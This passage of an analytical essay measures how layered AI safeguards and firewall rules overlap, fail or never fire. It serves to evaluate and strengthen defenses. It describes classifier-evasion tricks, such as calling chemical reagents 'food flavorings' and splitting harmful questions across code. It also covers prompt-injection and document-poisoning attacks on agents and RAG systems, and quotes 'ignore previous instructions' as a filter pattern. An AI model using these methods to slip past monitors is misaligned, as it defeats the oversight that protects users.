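OpenAI screens GPT-6 Astra's users and trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from those flagged as potentially high risk. An attacker who avoids the flag gets the ordinary, less cautious model. For misaligned behavior by the model itself, OpenAI added broader monitoring that covers all external use of Astra with tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". The card's jailbreak scores cover only the main model, so they can't supply either factor in the formula.

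Google DeepMind gives the most detail on separate classifiers. Its chosen probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash each missed 8.6% of short attacks. The probe missed 26% of conversations that became harmful over several turns and 42% of attacks rewritten as stories, while Flash missed 14% and 21%. These rates come from test sets, with the probe's threshold set for a yes-or-no verdict. A cascade can use a lower threshold and escalate more inputs, so multiplying these rates wouldn't give the catch rate of the cascade in use.

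### Checks that need a certain form of input

A check can also receive every harmful case but lack the information it needs to catch them. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) tested four defenses for an AI agent's memory, which stores facts from a conversation and retrieves them later. One, a provenance check, blocks any message that didn't come from the user. The test conversations had no field for a message's origin, so the software labeled every message as the user's, and the check could not fire on any of the 2,250 messages it examined.

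Attackers can create the same problem deliberately. An older Anthropic system had one classifier for the user's prompt and another that read only the model's answer. Attackers got the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which made its answers look harmless without the prompt. They also scattered a harmful question across pieces of code, so that the prompt looked harmless too. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the prompt. The rate of high-risk vulnerabilities fell by about half, from 13 in 695,000 attack queries to 2 in 226,000.

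Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) suspect in *NRT-Bench* that a model's writing style can unintentionally have a similar effect. Their benchmark simulates a nuclear power plant's control room. Five AI agents, all running on the same language model, operate the plant while an attacker sends them messages over up to ten turns. An attack succeeds if the plant loses any of six critical safety functions. The researchers can switch on ten guardrails, including rules that two agents must approve serious actions and that agents must cite a procedure.

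Each condition had about 72 attack sessions. The table shows how often attacks succeeded with none of the ten guardrails and with all ten. One of the five agents is a safety advisor, which could also be switched off.

| Condition | GPT-5.4 mini | Change in points | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation, advisor on | 18.1% → 1.4% | −16.7 | 33.3% → 43.1% | +9.8 |
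| Normal operation, advisor off | 26.4% → 20.8% | −5.6 | 38.2% → 33.3% | −4.9 |
| Accident, advisor on | 40.3% → 29.2% | −11.1 | 33.3% → 33.3% | 0 |
| Accident, advisor off | 23.6% → 29.2% | +5.6 | 40.8% → 44.4% | +3.6 |

The paper's text highlights the cuts of 16.7 and 11.1 points for GPT-5.4 mini and the rise of 9.8 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. (It assigns the 11.1-point cut to the accident without the advisor, but its own table of results puts it in the accident with the advisor on.)

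The guardrails fire only when an agent writes something they can classify, such as a request for an action, a citation of a procedure or an escalation. Lee and colleagues suggest that Claude Haiku 4.5 may put more of its harmful turns into ordinary prose, which the guardrails can't classify. That would explain why the guardrails help less with this model, but not why attacks would succeed more often than with no guardrails at all.

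The rise from 33.3% to 43.1% is only seven more successful attacks out of 72, which could easily be chance. The fall from 13 successes to 1 for GPT-5.4 mini is much harder to attribute to chance. The researchers conclude that the direction of the effect depends on the model and not on the configuration, but the table shows a rise and a fall for each model. The researchers also generated new attacks for each model in this experiment, so part of the difference may come from the attacks.

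The difference between the models may come as much from the advisor's bad advice as from a lack of structured text. In normal operation with the guardrails on, switching on the advisor cut attack success from 20.8% to 1.4% for GPT-5.4 mini but raised it from 33.3% to 43.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. In the logs, the Claude advisor approved many requests from attackers posing as authorities that the GPT advisor rejected.

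### Checks that interfere with each other

In Bhowmik's tests, an anomaly screen checks each message before the agent extracts memories from it, and a reranker later checks the memories retrieved for each question and drops suspicious ones. When the screen blocks a message, the agent also extracts different memories from the messages that follow, which changes what the reranker receives.

The screen blocked one message in each of three conversations and none in the other two. Across three runs of the first three conversations, the reranker dropped 104 memories when it ran alone and 30 when all four defenses were on. In the other two, it dropped 65 alone and 71 with all four on. This pattern would fit an early block starving a later check, but Bhowmik doesn't treat the overall decrease as an interaction, because the reranker received different sets of memories. The repeated runs of the first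 three conversations were also nearly identical, so they amount to little more than three comparisons. None of the conversations contained attacks, so the lost firings were all false alarms.

The first attempt to combine the four defenses failed. Each defense was wrapped around the next, with the memory store at the center. The reranker's code was written to access the store directly, but it reached another defense instead and raised an error on every question. Before the reported runs, Bhowmik fixed the code to search through the wrappers until it reaches the store.

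The fault was easy to find because the program crashed. An earlier version treated a failed call to the reranker's language model as a verdict of "trust". If this error had also counted as "trust", the reranker would have kept every memory, and the log would have looked as if the check had worked and found nothing suspicious.

Two checks can interfere with each other even when neither is meant to depend on the other. Sullivan and Locasto, in *Defining a Model for Defense-In-Depth*, ran pairs of commercial antivirus programs on the same computer and gave them standard test files, which are harmless but should set off any antivirus program. Pairing the programs caused a failure to detect in 5.4% of tests and a failure to protect in 24.7%. In 10.8%, it caused what they call an absolute protection failure, presumably meaning that neither program protected the computer. Their short conference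 poster doesn't define these terms or explain what went wrong inside the programs, so the figures show that interference can happen but are a poor guide to how often it happens in other systems.

Sullivan and Locasto also propose mapping such dependencies by drawing the checks as points and the flow of data as arrows. If a path leads from one check to another, the first may interfere with the second. No such path exists when both checks receive the original data separately and both must approve it. For a language model, this would mean giving each check the user's original message, even if another check has already rewritten a copy.

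### When the earlier stage changes

A later classifier trained only on traffic that an earlier check passes to it can become less accurate when that check changes, even if the classifier stays the same. Suppose the earlier check, S, receives 1,000 harmful and 99,000 harmless requests, and escalates 900 of the harmful ones and 4,950 of the harmless ones to the later classifier, G. About 15% of the requests G receives are harmful. The company retrains G on this traffic until its scores match the actual share of harmful requests, so that half of the requests scoring 0.5 are harmful.

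An engineer then loosens S so that it escalates 990 harmful and 19,800 harmless requests. Now less than 5% of the requests G receives are harmful. If the new requests otherwise resemble the old ones, a request that G scores at 0.5 has only about a 22% chance of being harmful. G will block many more harmless requests at the same threshold.

The company can correct this by adjusting the threshold, but that won't fix the other problem. Like M's log behind K, G's retraining data has a gap. It contains nothing like the 90 additional harmful requests, which S used to clear. G may therefore catch few of them, in which case loosening S gains less than the cap would suggest.

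The Gemini experiments tested a similar gap, in prompt length, though no filter caused it. An attention probe, which gives more weight to some parts of a text than to others, missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones after training only on short prompts. A probe of the same type that also trained on long prompts missed 1.3% of the long attacks, but its training cost 22 times as much.

A classifier can sometimes work well on kinds of input that were missing from its training data. The probe that Google chose was also trained only on short prompts, but it missed just 3% of the long attacks. Another design erred the other way and flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. So a company can't predict whether changing the earlier stage will make the later classifier miss more attacks or block more harmless requests, and it has to test the classifier on the new traffic.

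Training a later check on data that hasn't passed through the earlier one avoids this gap in its training set. Anthropic trains its classifiers on synthetic conversations, so changing the earlier check doesn't by itself remove any kind of request from the training set.

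## Proving that a rule can never fire

Network engineers have studied dead checks for decades, because firewalls have the same fault in a simpler form. A firewall decides which packets of data may enter or leave a network by comparing each packet with an ordered list of rules. Each rule has a condition, such as a range of source addresses, and an action, usually accept or deny. In a first-match list, the firewall applies the first rule that fits a packet and ignores the rest. Some firewalls apply the last rule that fits, but engineers can reorder such a list into a first-match one.

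In *FIREMAN*, Yuan, Mai and colleagues describe a tool that analyzes lists of firewall rules. They open with a list of two rules. The first accepts all outgoing TCP traffic from a local network. The second denies TCP traffic from part of that network to port 3127, a known back door for the MyDoom worm. The second rule would work by itself, but it never fires because the first has already accepted everything it would deny. Software can prove this from the text of the rules, without any test traffic.

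### Shadowing and redundancy

A rule is shadowed if earlier rules match every packet it would match. A rule is redundant if removing it wouldn't change what the firewall does with any packet. These definitions overlap, and authors divide the cases differently.

In *Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies*, Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues (2005) call a rule shadowed only if the earlier rule takes a different action. Yuan and colleagues do the same, as do Karoui, Ben Ftima and Ben Ghezala (2013) in *Distributed Firewalls and IDS Interoperability Checking Based on a Formal Approach*. In *Misconfiguration Management of Network Security Components*, Cuppens, Cuppens-Boulahia and García-Alfaro (2019) call a rule shadowed whatever the earlier rule's action, and use "redundant" only for rules that can still fire.

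| Case | If shadowing requires a different action | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The rule never fires, and earlier rules do the opposite | shadowed | shadowed |
| The rule never fires, and earlier rules do the same | redundant | shadowed |
| The rule fires, but a later rule would do the same | redundant | redundant |

The second keyword list behind K can never fire. Because every check in a veto pipeline has the same action, the list is redundant in one vocabulary and shadowed in the other. The action matters more when a pipeline also has an allowlist, which clears requests. A blocking rule may waste compute if an earlier blocking rule covers it, but it is a security hole if an earlier allowlist does, as with the MyDoom rule.

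The last row of the table shows that a rule can fire every day and still be redundant. In an example by Cuppens and colleagues, one rule denies sources 10 to 50, the next accepts 40 to 70, and the last accepts 50 to 80. The middle rule decides only sources 51 to 70, which the last rule would accept anyway. Its firing count makes it look useful, as K's does in the company's log.

### Two rules that cover a third

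A dead rule is harder to spot when no single earlier rule covers it. The following list adapts an example from *FIREMAN*. The number after the slash is how many of an address's 32 bits are fixed, so a /24 block contains 256 addresses and a /25 block contains 128.

| Rule | Action | Source block | Last number of the address |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | deny | 10.0.0.0/25 | 0–127 |
| 2 | deny | 10.0.0.128/25 | 128–255 |
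| 3 | accept | 10.0.0.0/24 | 0–255 |

Rule 3 can never fire, because rules 1 and 2 together deny the whole block. A tool that compares rules in pairs misses this, because it finds separately that rule 1 covers half of rule 3 and that rule 2 covers half. Each pair looks like a narrow exception followed by a general rule, which administrators often write on purpose. Al-Shaer and colleagues call this pattern a generalization and treat it as a warning, not an error, so the administrator would get only two warnings about rule 3.

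The remedy is to subtract the earlier matches one at a time. Rule 3 starts with addresses 0 to 255. Subtracting rule 1 leaves 128 to 255, and subtracting rule 2 leaves nothing. In general, if Pᵢ is the set of packets that fit rule i, the rule can never fire exactly when

Pᵢ ⊆ P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ … ∪ Pᵢ₋₁

Yuan and colleagues' tool records which packets earlier rules have accepted and which they have denied. When it finds a rule with no packets left to match, it checks these records to see whether the earlier rules treated that rule's packets the same way or the opposite way.

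Sometimes one earlier rule takes the same action as the later rule on part of its traffic, and another takes the opposite action on the rest. Cuppens and colleagues give an example in which rule 4 denies traffic from sources 15 to 45 to destinations 25 to 30. Rule 1 has already denied the traffic from sources 15 to 30, and rule 2 has accepted the traffic from sources 31 to 45. Rule 4 can therefore never fire, and the traffic from sources 31 to 45 gets through even though rule 4 was written to stop it. Yuan and colleagues' classification understates the problem by treating it as a redundancy combined with a correlation (a partial overlap between rules with different actions).

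Subtraction can leave more pieces when rules have more fields. If a rule covers sources 1 to 50 and destinations 1 to 50, and an earlier rule covers sources 10 to 40 and destinations 20 to 30, the remainder is a square with a rectangular hole. Cuppens and colleagues' algorithm stores this as four rectangles. With five fields, one subtraction can leave up to ten pieces, and the next rule may cut each of them again.

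### Two firewalls in a row

Large networks often put one firewall behind another, so a packet has to pass both. This arrangement is the closest match to a pipeline of AI safeguards.

A rule in an inner firewall is dead if the outer firewall blocks every packet the rule matches. *An Algebra for Two-Layer Cloud Filtering* (2026) gives an example in which an ordered rule list protects a whole subnet and a separate "security group" protects each machine. An administrator opens port 22 in the security group so that operators can log in, but the subnet's list denies port 22. The rule looks active in every console, yet it can never admit a packet. Tools that test whether a given packet gets through don't reveal which rules are dead. The paper's method intersects the packets the rule matches with those the subnet's list accepts, and the rule is dead if the result is empty.

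Operators usually discover that fault when they can't log in. But if the inner firewall denies traffic that the outer one already denies, nobody has reason to complain. Al-Shaer and colleagues class the inner rule as an anomaly because it is unnecessary. Yuan and colleagues treat repeated denials within one firewall as errors but are more lenient across two firewalls, where the inner rule still protects the network if an attacker takes over the outer one. In the terms used for AI safeguards, such a rule is dead while the outer firewall works and dormant as a backup.

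*Aggregating and Deploying Network Access Control Policies* (Alfaro, Cuppens and Cuppens-Boulahia, 2008) adds a good reason to record these duplicates even when they are deliberate. If the inner rule ever fires, at least one of the two firewalls isn't working properly. An AI company could likewise use a provably dead check to detect failures in the check in front of it.

The proof has to cover every route to the inner firewall. Yuan and colleagues describe networks where traffic can switch paths after a link fails, and a packet that one path blocks may get in through another. They therefore assume traffic may take any path the wiring allows. An AI agent may also have several ways to act (Toyoda and colleagues list 15 paths), and a permission rule that can never fire on one path may be the only protection on another.

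### How common dead rules are

Hazelhurst's *Algorithms for Analysing Firewall and Router Access Lists* reports an early audit of a real list of about 55 rules, about 5 of which were redundant. Most of these were copies of a rule already on the list. In other cases, the later rule's addresses fell within an earlier rule's wider range.

Yuan and colleagues analyzed three real configurations with 379 rules. They found no shadowed rules by their definition and seven redundancies, five of them in a list of 36 rules. At least two of the rules in that list could never fire, because they accepted traffic between single machines in a block that an earlier rule had accepted entirely. The other two redundancies were denials at the end of a list that denies everything left over. Those rules could fire but made no difference, and the administrator agreed to remove them.

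Al-Shaer and colleagues asked 12 network administrators to write rules for a given policy. Experts made mistakes in about 8% of the rules for a single firewall and 18% of the rules for a network of three. For beginners, the figures were 27% and 39%. These figures include every kind of anomaly, so the share of rules that can never fire is smaller. They also come from an exercise, so they don't reflect how years of review or accumulated clutter would change a list.

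A larger survey by Avishai Wool, summarized in Zaliva's *Applying static code analysis to firewall policies* (2009), found that all 37 firewalls it examined were misconfigured. But many of the errors it counted were rules that let in too much traffic, so it isn't evidence that dead rules are equally common. The 2026 cloud paper compared its detector with a brute-force check on millions of packets, which tests whether the method is correct but doesn't measure how often administrators write dead rules. The published counts are too small and too varied to give a typical rate, but they show that dead rules get into lists that people maintain by hand.

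Sarker (2026) uses firewall logs to look for shadowed and redundant rules, by reconstructing which rule decided what happened to each packet. This can show an administrator how a fault affects real traffic, but logs cannot prove that a rule will never fire.

### Why the proof can be hard, and the tools that find it

Elmallah and Gouda, in *Hardness of Firewall Analysis*, proved that 13 firewall analysis problems, including redundancy, are NP-hard, so any method that always gives the right answer is very likely to be extremely slow on some lists.

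Elmallah and Gouda's proof starts with 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle. Given a set of clauses, such as "a or b or not c", the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. They turn each variable into a one-bit field, so that each packet represents one possible choice. Each clause becomes a rule that accepts exactly the packets that break it. The clause above fails only when a and b are false and c is true, so its rule accepts packets with the values 0, 0 and 1. A final rule discards the remaining packets, which break no clause, so it can fire exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast test for whether the last rule on a list can never fire could therefore be used to solve every such puzzle quickly.

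For a list of 2,000 rules that examine 120 bits, the worst case is on the order of 2,000 × 2¹²⁰ steps, or about 10³⁹. Treating the bits as five whole numbers, such as addresses and ports, cuts this to about 2,000⁶ steps, or 6 × 10¹⁹, which is still far too many.

Real lists are much easier than the worst case. Elmallah and Gouda cite experiments in which a SAT solver, a program built for such logic puzzles, settled many questions about firewalls of about 2,000 rules in less than five seconds each. They also describe a much faster method for checking whether a firewall has a given property. This method occasionally reports that a firewall has a property it lacks, though the chance of this was close to zero in simulations.

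Binary decision diagrams are another common tool. A diagram represents a set of packets as a chart of yes-or-no questions about single bits, with identical branches merged. If the order of the questions is fixed, two equal sets always produce the same diagram, so a program can tell at once whether a subtraction has left nothing. Hazelhurst converted an internet provider's list of just over 430 rules into a diagram in about 20 seconds on a computer of the time. Yuan and colleagues' tool checked an 800-rule list in under three seconds. Yuan and colleagues report that its running time grows in proportion to the number of rules. This is consistent with the hardness result because their measure counts each operation on a diagram as one step, and in bad cases the diagrams can become enormous.

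Hazelhurst's tool can also compare an old rule list with a new one and show every packet whose treatment changes. This is useful when an engineer edits an early rule, because the edit may allow a later rule that could never fire to start firing.

Administrators don't need to see the details of the analysis. *Platform-Independent Firewall Policy Representation* (2008) describes a tool that warns users about rules that will never be used, much as a compiler warns programmers about unreachable code. Zaliva extends the comparison by analyzing firewall rules as a program. This helps with modern firewalls, whose rules can jump to other parts of the list or call a group of rules and return.

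### Which AI safeguards allow a proof

The same methods work for any AI safeguard whose condition is explicit. *Conflict-Free Policy Languages for Probabilistic ML Predicates* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies a language for rules that send each prompt to a suitable model or block it. The paper concludes that solvers can settle conflicts between rules based on keywords, user groups or the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads).

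Some proofs take one line. If a filter blocks every prompt containing "ignore previous", a later rule for "ignore previous instructions" can never fire, because any text with the longer phrase also contains the shorter one. A limit of ten requests per second can never fire after a limit of five, provided both count the same requests over the same seconds. But if the earlier limit applies to each IP address and the later one to each account, a user with several addresses can still trigger the later one.

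The covering problem from the firewall example can also occur in tool permissions. Suppose one rule bars guests from every tool that changes files, another bars staff from the same tools, and a third lets all users edit a shared calendar file. If guests and staff are the only account types, the third rule can never fire, though neither earlier rule covers it alone. If the company later adds accounts for contractors, the rule starts to fire, and contractors can edit a file that staff can't. The company therefore has to repeat the proof whenever the list of possible inputs changes. The proof also fails if a step between the earlier and later checks rewrites the prompt.

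Rules based on similarity of meaning are a partial exception. An embedding model turns each text into a direction in a space with many dimensions, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. A rule can fire on every text within a set angle of a reference direction, and these directions form a round cap on a sphere. Liu and colleagues point out that two such rules can both fire on the same text only if their caps overlap, which a program can check from the reference directions and angles.

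The same geometry can show that a rule can never fire. Suppose an early filter blocks everything within 60 degrees of its reference direction, and a later filter covers everything within 26 degrees of a direction 30 degrees away from the first. The later filter's cap reaches at most 56 degrees from the early filter's reference direction, so it lies entirely inside the early cap and the later filter never fires. If part of the later cap lies outside the early one, the later filter may still never fire, because there may be no text that points in those directions.

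For most learned classifiers, such as jailbreak detectors, there is no comparable calculation. A classifier blocks a definite set of texts, but the only description of that set is the classifier itself, which may have billions of numerical weights. A program can't subtract that set from another as it subtracts a block of addresses. Liu and colleagues call conflicts between such classifiers undecidable without knowledge of the inputs they will receive. Strictly speaking, for fixed classifiers and a maximum prompt length, a computer could settle the question by trying every possible text, but a model with 100,000 different tokens has 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 20 tokens.

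A proof is still possible when it doesn't depend on what the classifier has learned. If a company runs the same classifier twice on the same text, first blocking scores above 0.5 and later blocking scores above 0.9, the later check can never fire because every score above 0.9 is also above 0.5.

Two classifiers can overlap in ways that their labels don't suggest. In Liu and colleagues' example, a question about quantum tunneling scores 0.52 for mathematics and 0.89 for science. Both pass the threshold of 0.5, and the mathematics rule wins because it comes first. Liu and colleagues use the term "soft shadowing" for cases where an earlier rule wins most of the time in this way. Their compiler can warn about some likely overlaps, such as two labels that list the same category. For overlaps that it can't find in the rules, developers write sample prompts and state which rule should handle each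 one.

The company's monitor, M, runs behind K and G. M's two unique catches show that it isn't dead. If it had caught nothing, no solver could have determined whether it was dead, because nobody can write down everything that G blocks. The company could only have estimated from its test cases how rarely M would add a catch.

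## Measuring what each check adds

To estimate how often M would add a catch, the company needs M's results on requests that K and G have already stopped. Ordinary logs don't contain these results because M never receives those requests. The company has to run a separate audit that applies every check to every test case, even after another check has blocked it.

### Filling in a verdict matrix

The audit produces a verdict matrix, a table with a row for each test case and a column for each check. The company can fill it in like this:

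1. Collect harmful and harmless cases, including harmless requests that look suspicious. Without harmless cases, a check that blocks everything would get a perfect score.
2. Turn off short-circuiting and run every check on every case. Record scores as well as verdicts, so that trying another threshold doesn't take another run, and keep errors and timeouts separate from passes.
3. Run the model with no defenses, store its answers, and run the output filters on them.
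4. Have people, or a classifier that isn't one of the checks, decide which answers are really harmful.

With three checks, each request falls into one of eight patterns. The 1,000 harmful requests in the invented example divide as follows.

| K | M | G | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| block | block | block | 238 |
| block | block | pass | 2 |
| block | pass | block | 57 |
| pass | block | block | 458 |
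| block | pass | pass | 3 |
| pass | block | pass | 2 |
| pass | pass | block | 207 |
| pass | pass | pass | 33 |

The company can use these counts to calculate what any combination of the three checks would catch in any order, as long as each check gives the same result wherever it runs. Without G, for example, the 207 requests that only G blocks would get through along with the 33 that no check blocks, for a total of 240.

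The run with no defenses shows which attacks succeed when no check is in place. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) found in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* that 71.4% of their attacks succeeded against undefended chatbots. A check that blocks one of the other 28.6% only duplicates the model's own resistance. One run may not be enough if results vary. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated their attack on the undefended model to see how closely two runs agree.

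When the model refuses a request, the company should leave the output filter's cell blank, because counting the refusal as a miss would make the filter look worse than it is. To find out whether the filter could catch harmful answers when the model fails to refuse, the company has to give it harmful answers written for the test.

Using one of the checks as the judge can make the whole matrix unreliable. Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, tested 48 combinations of safety instructions and filter settings on a small open model, using the same classifier to filter the answers and score the results. Abdulkadir warns that the filter and the score then share any blind spot. One setting replaced every answer that the classifier rated at least 50% likely to be harmful, yet the classifier still counted 44% of the final answers to malware requests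 as harmful. The classifier may have flagged the refusals themselves, or the program may have scored the answers before replacing them, and in either case the 44% doesn't measure how many harmful answers got through.

### Unique catches, gains and Shapley values

The company can now measure each check's contribution in three ways.

| Check | Unique catches | Gain in order K, M, G | Gain in order G, M, K | Shapley value |
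|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 3 | 300 | 3 | 112 |
| M | 2 | 460 | 4 | 311 |
| G | 207 | 207 | 960 | 544 |
| Sum | 212 | 967 | 967 | 967 |

Unique catches are the right measure for deciding whether to remove one check and keep all the others, but they are misleading when the company removes several at once. If the company ran an exact copy of G behind G, neither copy would have any unique catches, since each would block everything the other blocks. Removing both for that reason would reduce the company's total from 967 to 760. The company should remove one check at a time and recount after each removal.

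A check's gain in a given order is the number of cases it catches that the checks ahead of it missed. In a short-circuiting pipeline, this is also the number of times it fires, so the gain predicts how many alerts each check will raise. The measure is useful for deciding whether to buy a new check. Adding G catches 207 more cases if the company already has K and M, while adding M catches only 4 more if it already has G. However, the gain overrates early checks, as a log does, because it gives them full credit for cases that later checks would also have caught.

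The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, is a check's average gain over all possible orders. K gains 300, 300, 60, 3, 5 and 3 in the six orders, which average about 112. In general, for *n* checks, the value of check *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of the other checks, |S| is the number of checks in it, and v(S) is the number of cases that set catches. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the checks in S come before check *i*.

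Rozemberczki and Sarkar (2021), in *The Shapley Value of Classifiers in Ensemble Games*, used these values to measure what each classifier contributes to a group that decides by vote. The exact calculation takes so long for large groups that they rely on an approximation. A veto pipeline allows a shortcut. In a random order, every check that would block a given request is equally likely to come first, so each of them gets an equal share of the credit. K gets full credit for the 3 requests that only it blocks, half credit for the 2 it shares with M and the 57 it shares with G, and a third for the 238 that all three block:

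3 + 2/2 + 57/2 + 238/3 ≈ 112

Shapley values always add up to the total number of catches, which makes them useful for dividing credit or a budget among the teams that maintain the checks. They don't measure how many catches removing a check would lose. M's value is 311, but removing it loses only 2 catches. A team can also raise its share by duplicating its check. If the team behind G runs a second copy, the pipeline catches nothing new, but the two copies have a combined value of 669, compared with 544 for G alone. K's value falls to 83 and M's to 215.

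Figures from Ahmed and colleagues show that these measures can rank real checks differently. Their chatbots look up documents before answering, so an attacker can plant instructions in a document as well as in a message. One layer screens the user's message, another labels retrieved text by its source and instructs the model not to follow commands in it, and a third checks the answer. The team measured attack success for all eight combinations of these layers, so we can calculate each layer's contribution in percentage points.

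| Layer | Reduction alone | Reduction when added last | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message screening | 27.2 | 11.1 | 18.1 |
| Source labels | 19.6 | 15.4 | 16.5 |
| Answer audit | 32.8 | 20.2 | 25.5 |
| Sum | 79.6 | 46.7 | 60.1 |

Message screening does better than source labels when each works alone, but adding labels to the other two layers helps a company more than adding screening to the other two. In the paper's table, the reductions from layers tested alone add up to 79.6 points, while the full set achieves 60.1. By that measure, the combined effect is smaller than the sum of the individual contributions, not larger as stated in the abstract.

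### One matrix for more than 40 security products

Companies that buy ordinary security software have the same problem, because published tests usually rate each product alone. *ALDR* (2011) proposed scoring a set of products by the share of attacks that at least one of them detects, and warned that a product that does well alone may be completely redundant in a set. Boggs, Du and Stolfo (2014), in *Measuring Drive-by Download Defense in Depth*, built such a test for web pages that infect a visitor's computer.

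Security products examine different parts of an attack. A spam filter reads the email, a reputation service looks up the web address, an intrusion detector reads network traffic, and antivirus software scans the downloaded file. Boggs and colleagues stored all these parts together for each attack, so they could tell whether a spam filter and an antivirus program would both have stopped it.

Researchers took links from a feed of about a million spam emails a day and opened them on virtual computers with known security holes. Over five and a half weeks, they recorded 1,463 infections. Many came from nearly identical emails, so the team grouped the infections into 36 clusters, each presumably the work of one attacker. A product got credit for a cluster only if it detected every attack in it.

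| Products | Clusters detected, of 36 |
|---|---|
| Best antivirus program | 29 |
| Best reputation service | 22 |
| Both of these | 33 |
| Both, plus the intrusion detector Snort | 35 |
| Both, plus the spam filter SpamAssassin | 36 |

The reputation service detects 22 clusters alone but adds only 4 to those the antivirus program detects. Snort detects 27 alone but adds only 2 to what those two detect together, or none if the company has already installed SpamAssassin. Boggs and colleagues mention Snort as an option for redundancy, which is reasonable because Snort would matter if SpamAssassin failed. The spam filter probably did so well because every attack in the test arrived in widespread spam. It would have more trouble catching attackers who write a separate email for each victim.

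The team also sent harmless versions of the emails to ten people per cluster, treating human caution as another layer. Nobody clicked on the emails from 23 clusters, including one of the three that the antivirus program and the reputation service had both missed. The test was small, but it shows that the method works even for a layer that isn't software.

Detection rose as the attacks aged. On the first scan, the average product detected 11.3 of the 36 clusters. Weeks later, after updates, it detected 27.3. An audit that uses old attacks can make a check look much better than it is against new ones. The same could happen with an AI safeguard if its developer trained it on the public jailbreak prompts in the test.

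### What zero unique catches can prove

Snort has no unique catches among the 36 clusters once the other three products are in place, but its true rate need not be zero. Suppose a check is the only one that would catch a share *p* of all harmful cases. The chance that *n* independent test cases include none of these is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After zero unique catches in *n* cases, the company can say with 95% confidence that the true share is below about 3/*n*. For 36 cases the limit is about 8%, and for 1,000 cases it is 0.3%. A service that receives 100,000 harmful requests a year could still lose up to 300 catches by removing a check that had no unique catches in a test of 1,000.

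Near-copies don't count as independent cases. If Boggs and colleagues had used all 1,463 infections as *n*, the limit for Snort would have been 0.2%, even though the attacks came from only about 36 sources.

Small counts above zero are almost as uncertain. M's 2 unique catches in 1,000 cases are compatible with a true share of up to about 0.6%, so K's 3 are no evidence that K is more useful than M. The same 1,000 cases give M's solo catch rate as 70%, to within about three percentage points. The audit therefore needs far fewer cases to show that M is a strong backup than to measure how often M makes a unique catch.

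The bound also assumes that future attacks resemble the test cases, but attackers who learn which requests get through will send more of those.

### Testing the assembled pipeline

The matrix predicts the pipeline's results only if each check judges the same text regardless of which other checks are running. When a check rewrites the prompt or changes how the model answers, the company has to test the checks together. It should also let testers attack the whole pipeline and adapt to what they learn, since a matrix built from fixed cases can't show what a persistent attacker would find. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), a study of checks on agents' actions, Alotaibi and Ahmed combined separate measurements of their seven safeguards and got a false refusal rate of 60%, but the assembled stack's rate was 83%.

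A set of *n* checks has 2ⁿ possible combinations, which is 8 for three checks and 128 for seven. If that's too many to test, the most useful runs are the full pipeline, the model with no defenses, and the pipeline with each check removed in turn. Maiorano tested two families of defenses separately and then together with extra controls, but did not test how the full set would perform without one of the families.

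*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tests three layers of defense for a system that answers questions about UK building rules from a collection of documents. The attacker adds documents with false values, such as the wrong width for an escape stair. One layer filters retrieved documents by origin, another checks facts in a graph built from the documents, and a third checks each answer against its cited sources. The experiment ran all eight combinations of these layers, three times each.

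The origin filter raised accuracy on poisoned questions by 43.5 percentage points when it worked alone, but by only 14.8 points when the answer check was also on. The paper concludes that the layers interact too strongly for anyone to assign each a separate contribution. One could still calculate a Shapley value for the filter, but it would average the filter's effects in these two quite different situations.

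He's results also show why attack success alone is a bad measure of a pipeline. Six of the seven defended combinations met the target for reducing attacks. But every combination that included the answer check did so by refusing 69% to 80% of the poisoned questions, and accuracy on clean questions fell by as much as 74 points. In the main experiment, the answer check never found that a source contradicted an answer. The system withheld answers only because the check failed to confirm them. He therefore recommends publishing the refusal rate and the accuracy on clean questions beside every attack success rate.

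### What it means to switch a check off

In a veto pipeline, switching off a check means every request passes it. If a check instead rules on cases that an earlier stage escalates, the tester has to decide what happens to those cases when the check is off. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) found in *Deletion Is Not Substitution* that this decision can change the result more than fiftyfold.

The researchers studied BARBICAN, a gateway from their own research group that inspects what passes between an AI agent and its tools. Its early stages send borderline inputs to an arbitrator, a small neural classifier. In a test with 25,000 prompts, half of them attacks, the arbitrator received 7,453, and 97% of those were attacks. The table shows how many of the gateway's decisions changed when they switched the arbitrator off in different ways.

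| What happens to the arbitrator's cases | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| The gateway treats them as allowed, subject to later rules | 674 |
| They stay unresolved, and the gateway blocks most of them | 135 |
| The gateway treats them as attacks | 12 |

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also recommend a test they call substitution. The arbitrator runs as usual, but the researchers replace its answer with the same verdict every time. When the verdict was always "malicious", the gateway blocked 12 attacks that the real arbitrator had let through. When it was always "benign", the gateway let through 140 attacks that it had previously blocked. No other decisions changed, so a classifier in that position could affect only these 152 inputs, all of them attacks. An arbitrator therefore couldn't do better than always answering "malicious".

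The limit comes from the rules around the arbitrator. Even if the arbitrator correctly calls an input benign, the gateway blocks it unless a separate release rule applies. When the researchers used a stronger classifier, Prompt Guard 2, as the arbitrator, it classified 202 harmless inputs as benign, but the gateway blocked all of them. In an earlier stage, the same classifier changed 1,015 decisions, caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms.

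The catch rate was 81% with Prompt Guard 2 in only the earlier position, but fell to 76% with it in both. The new classifier had changed the scores that a release rule depends on, so the rule, which had let nothing through in the original system, now let through 735 inputs. Testing the two positions separately would not have revealed this.

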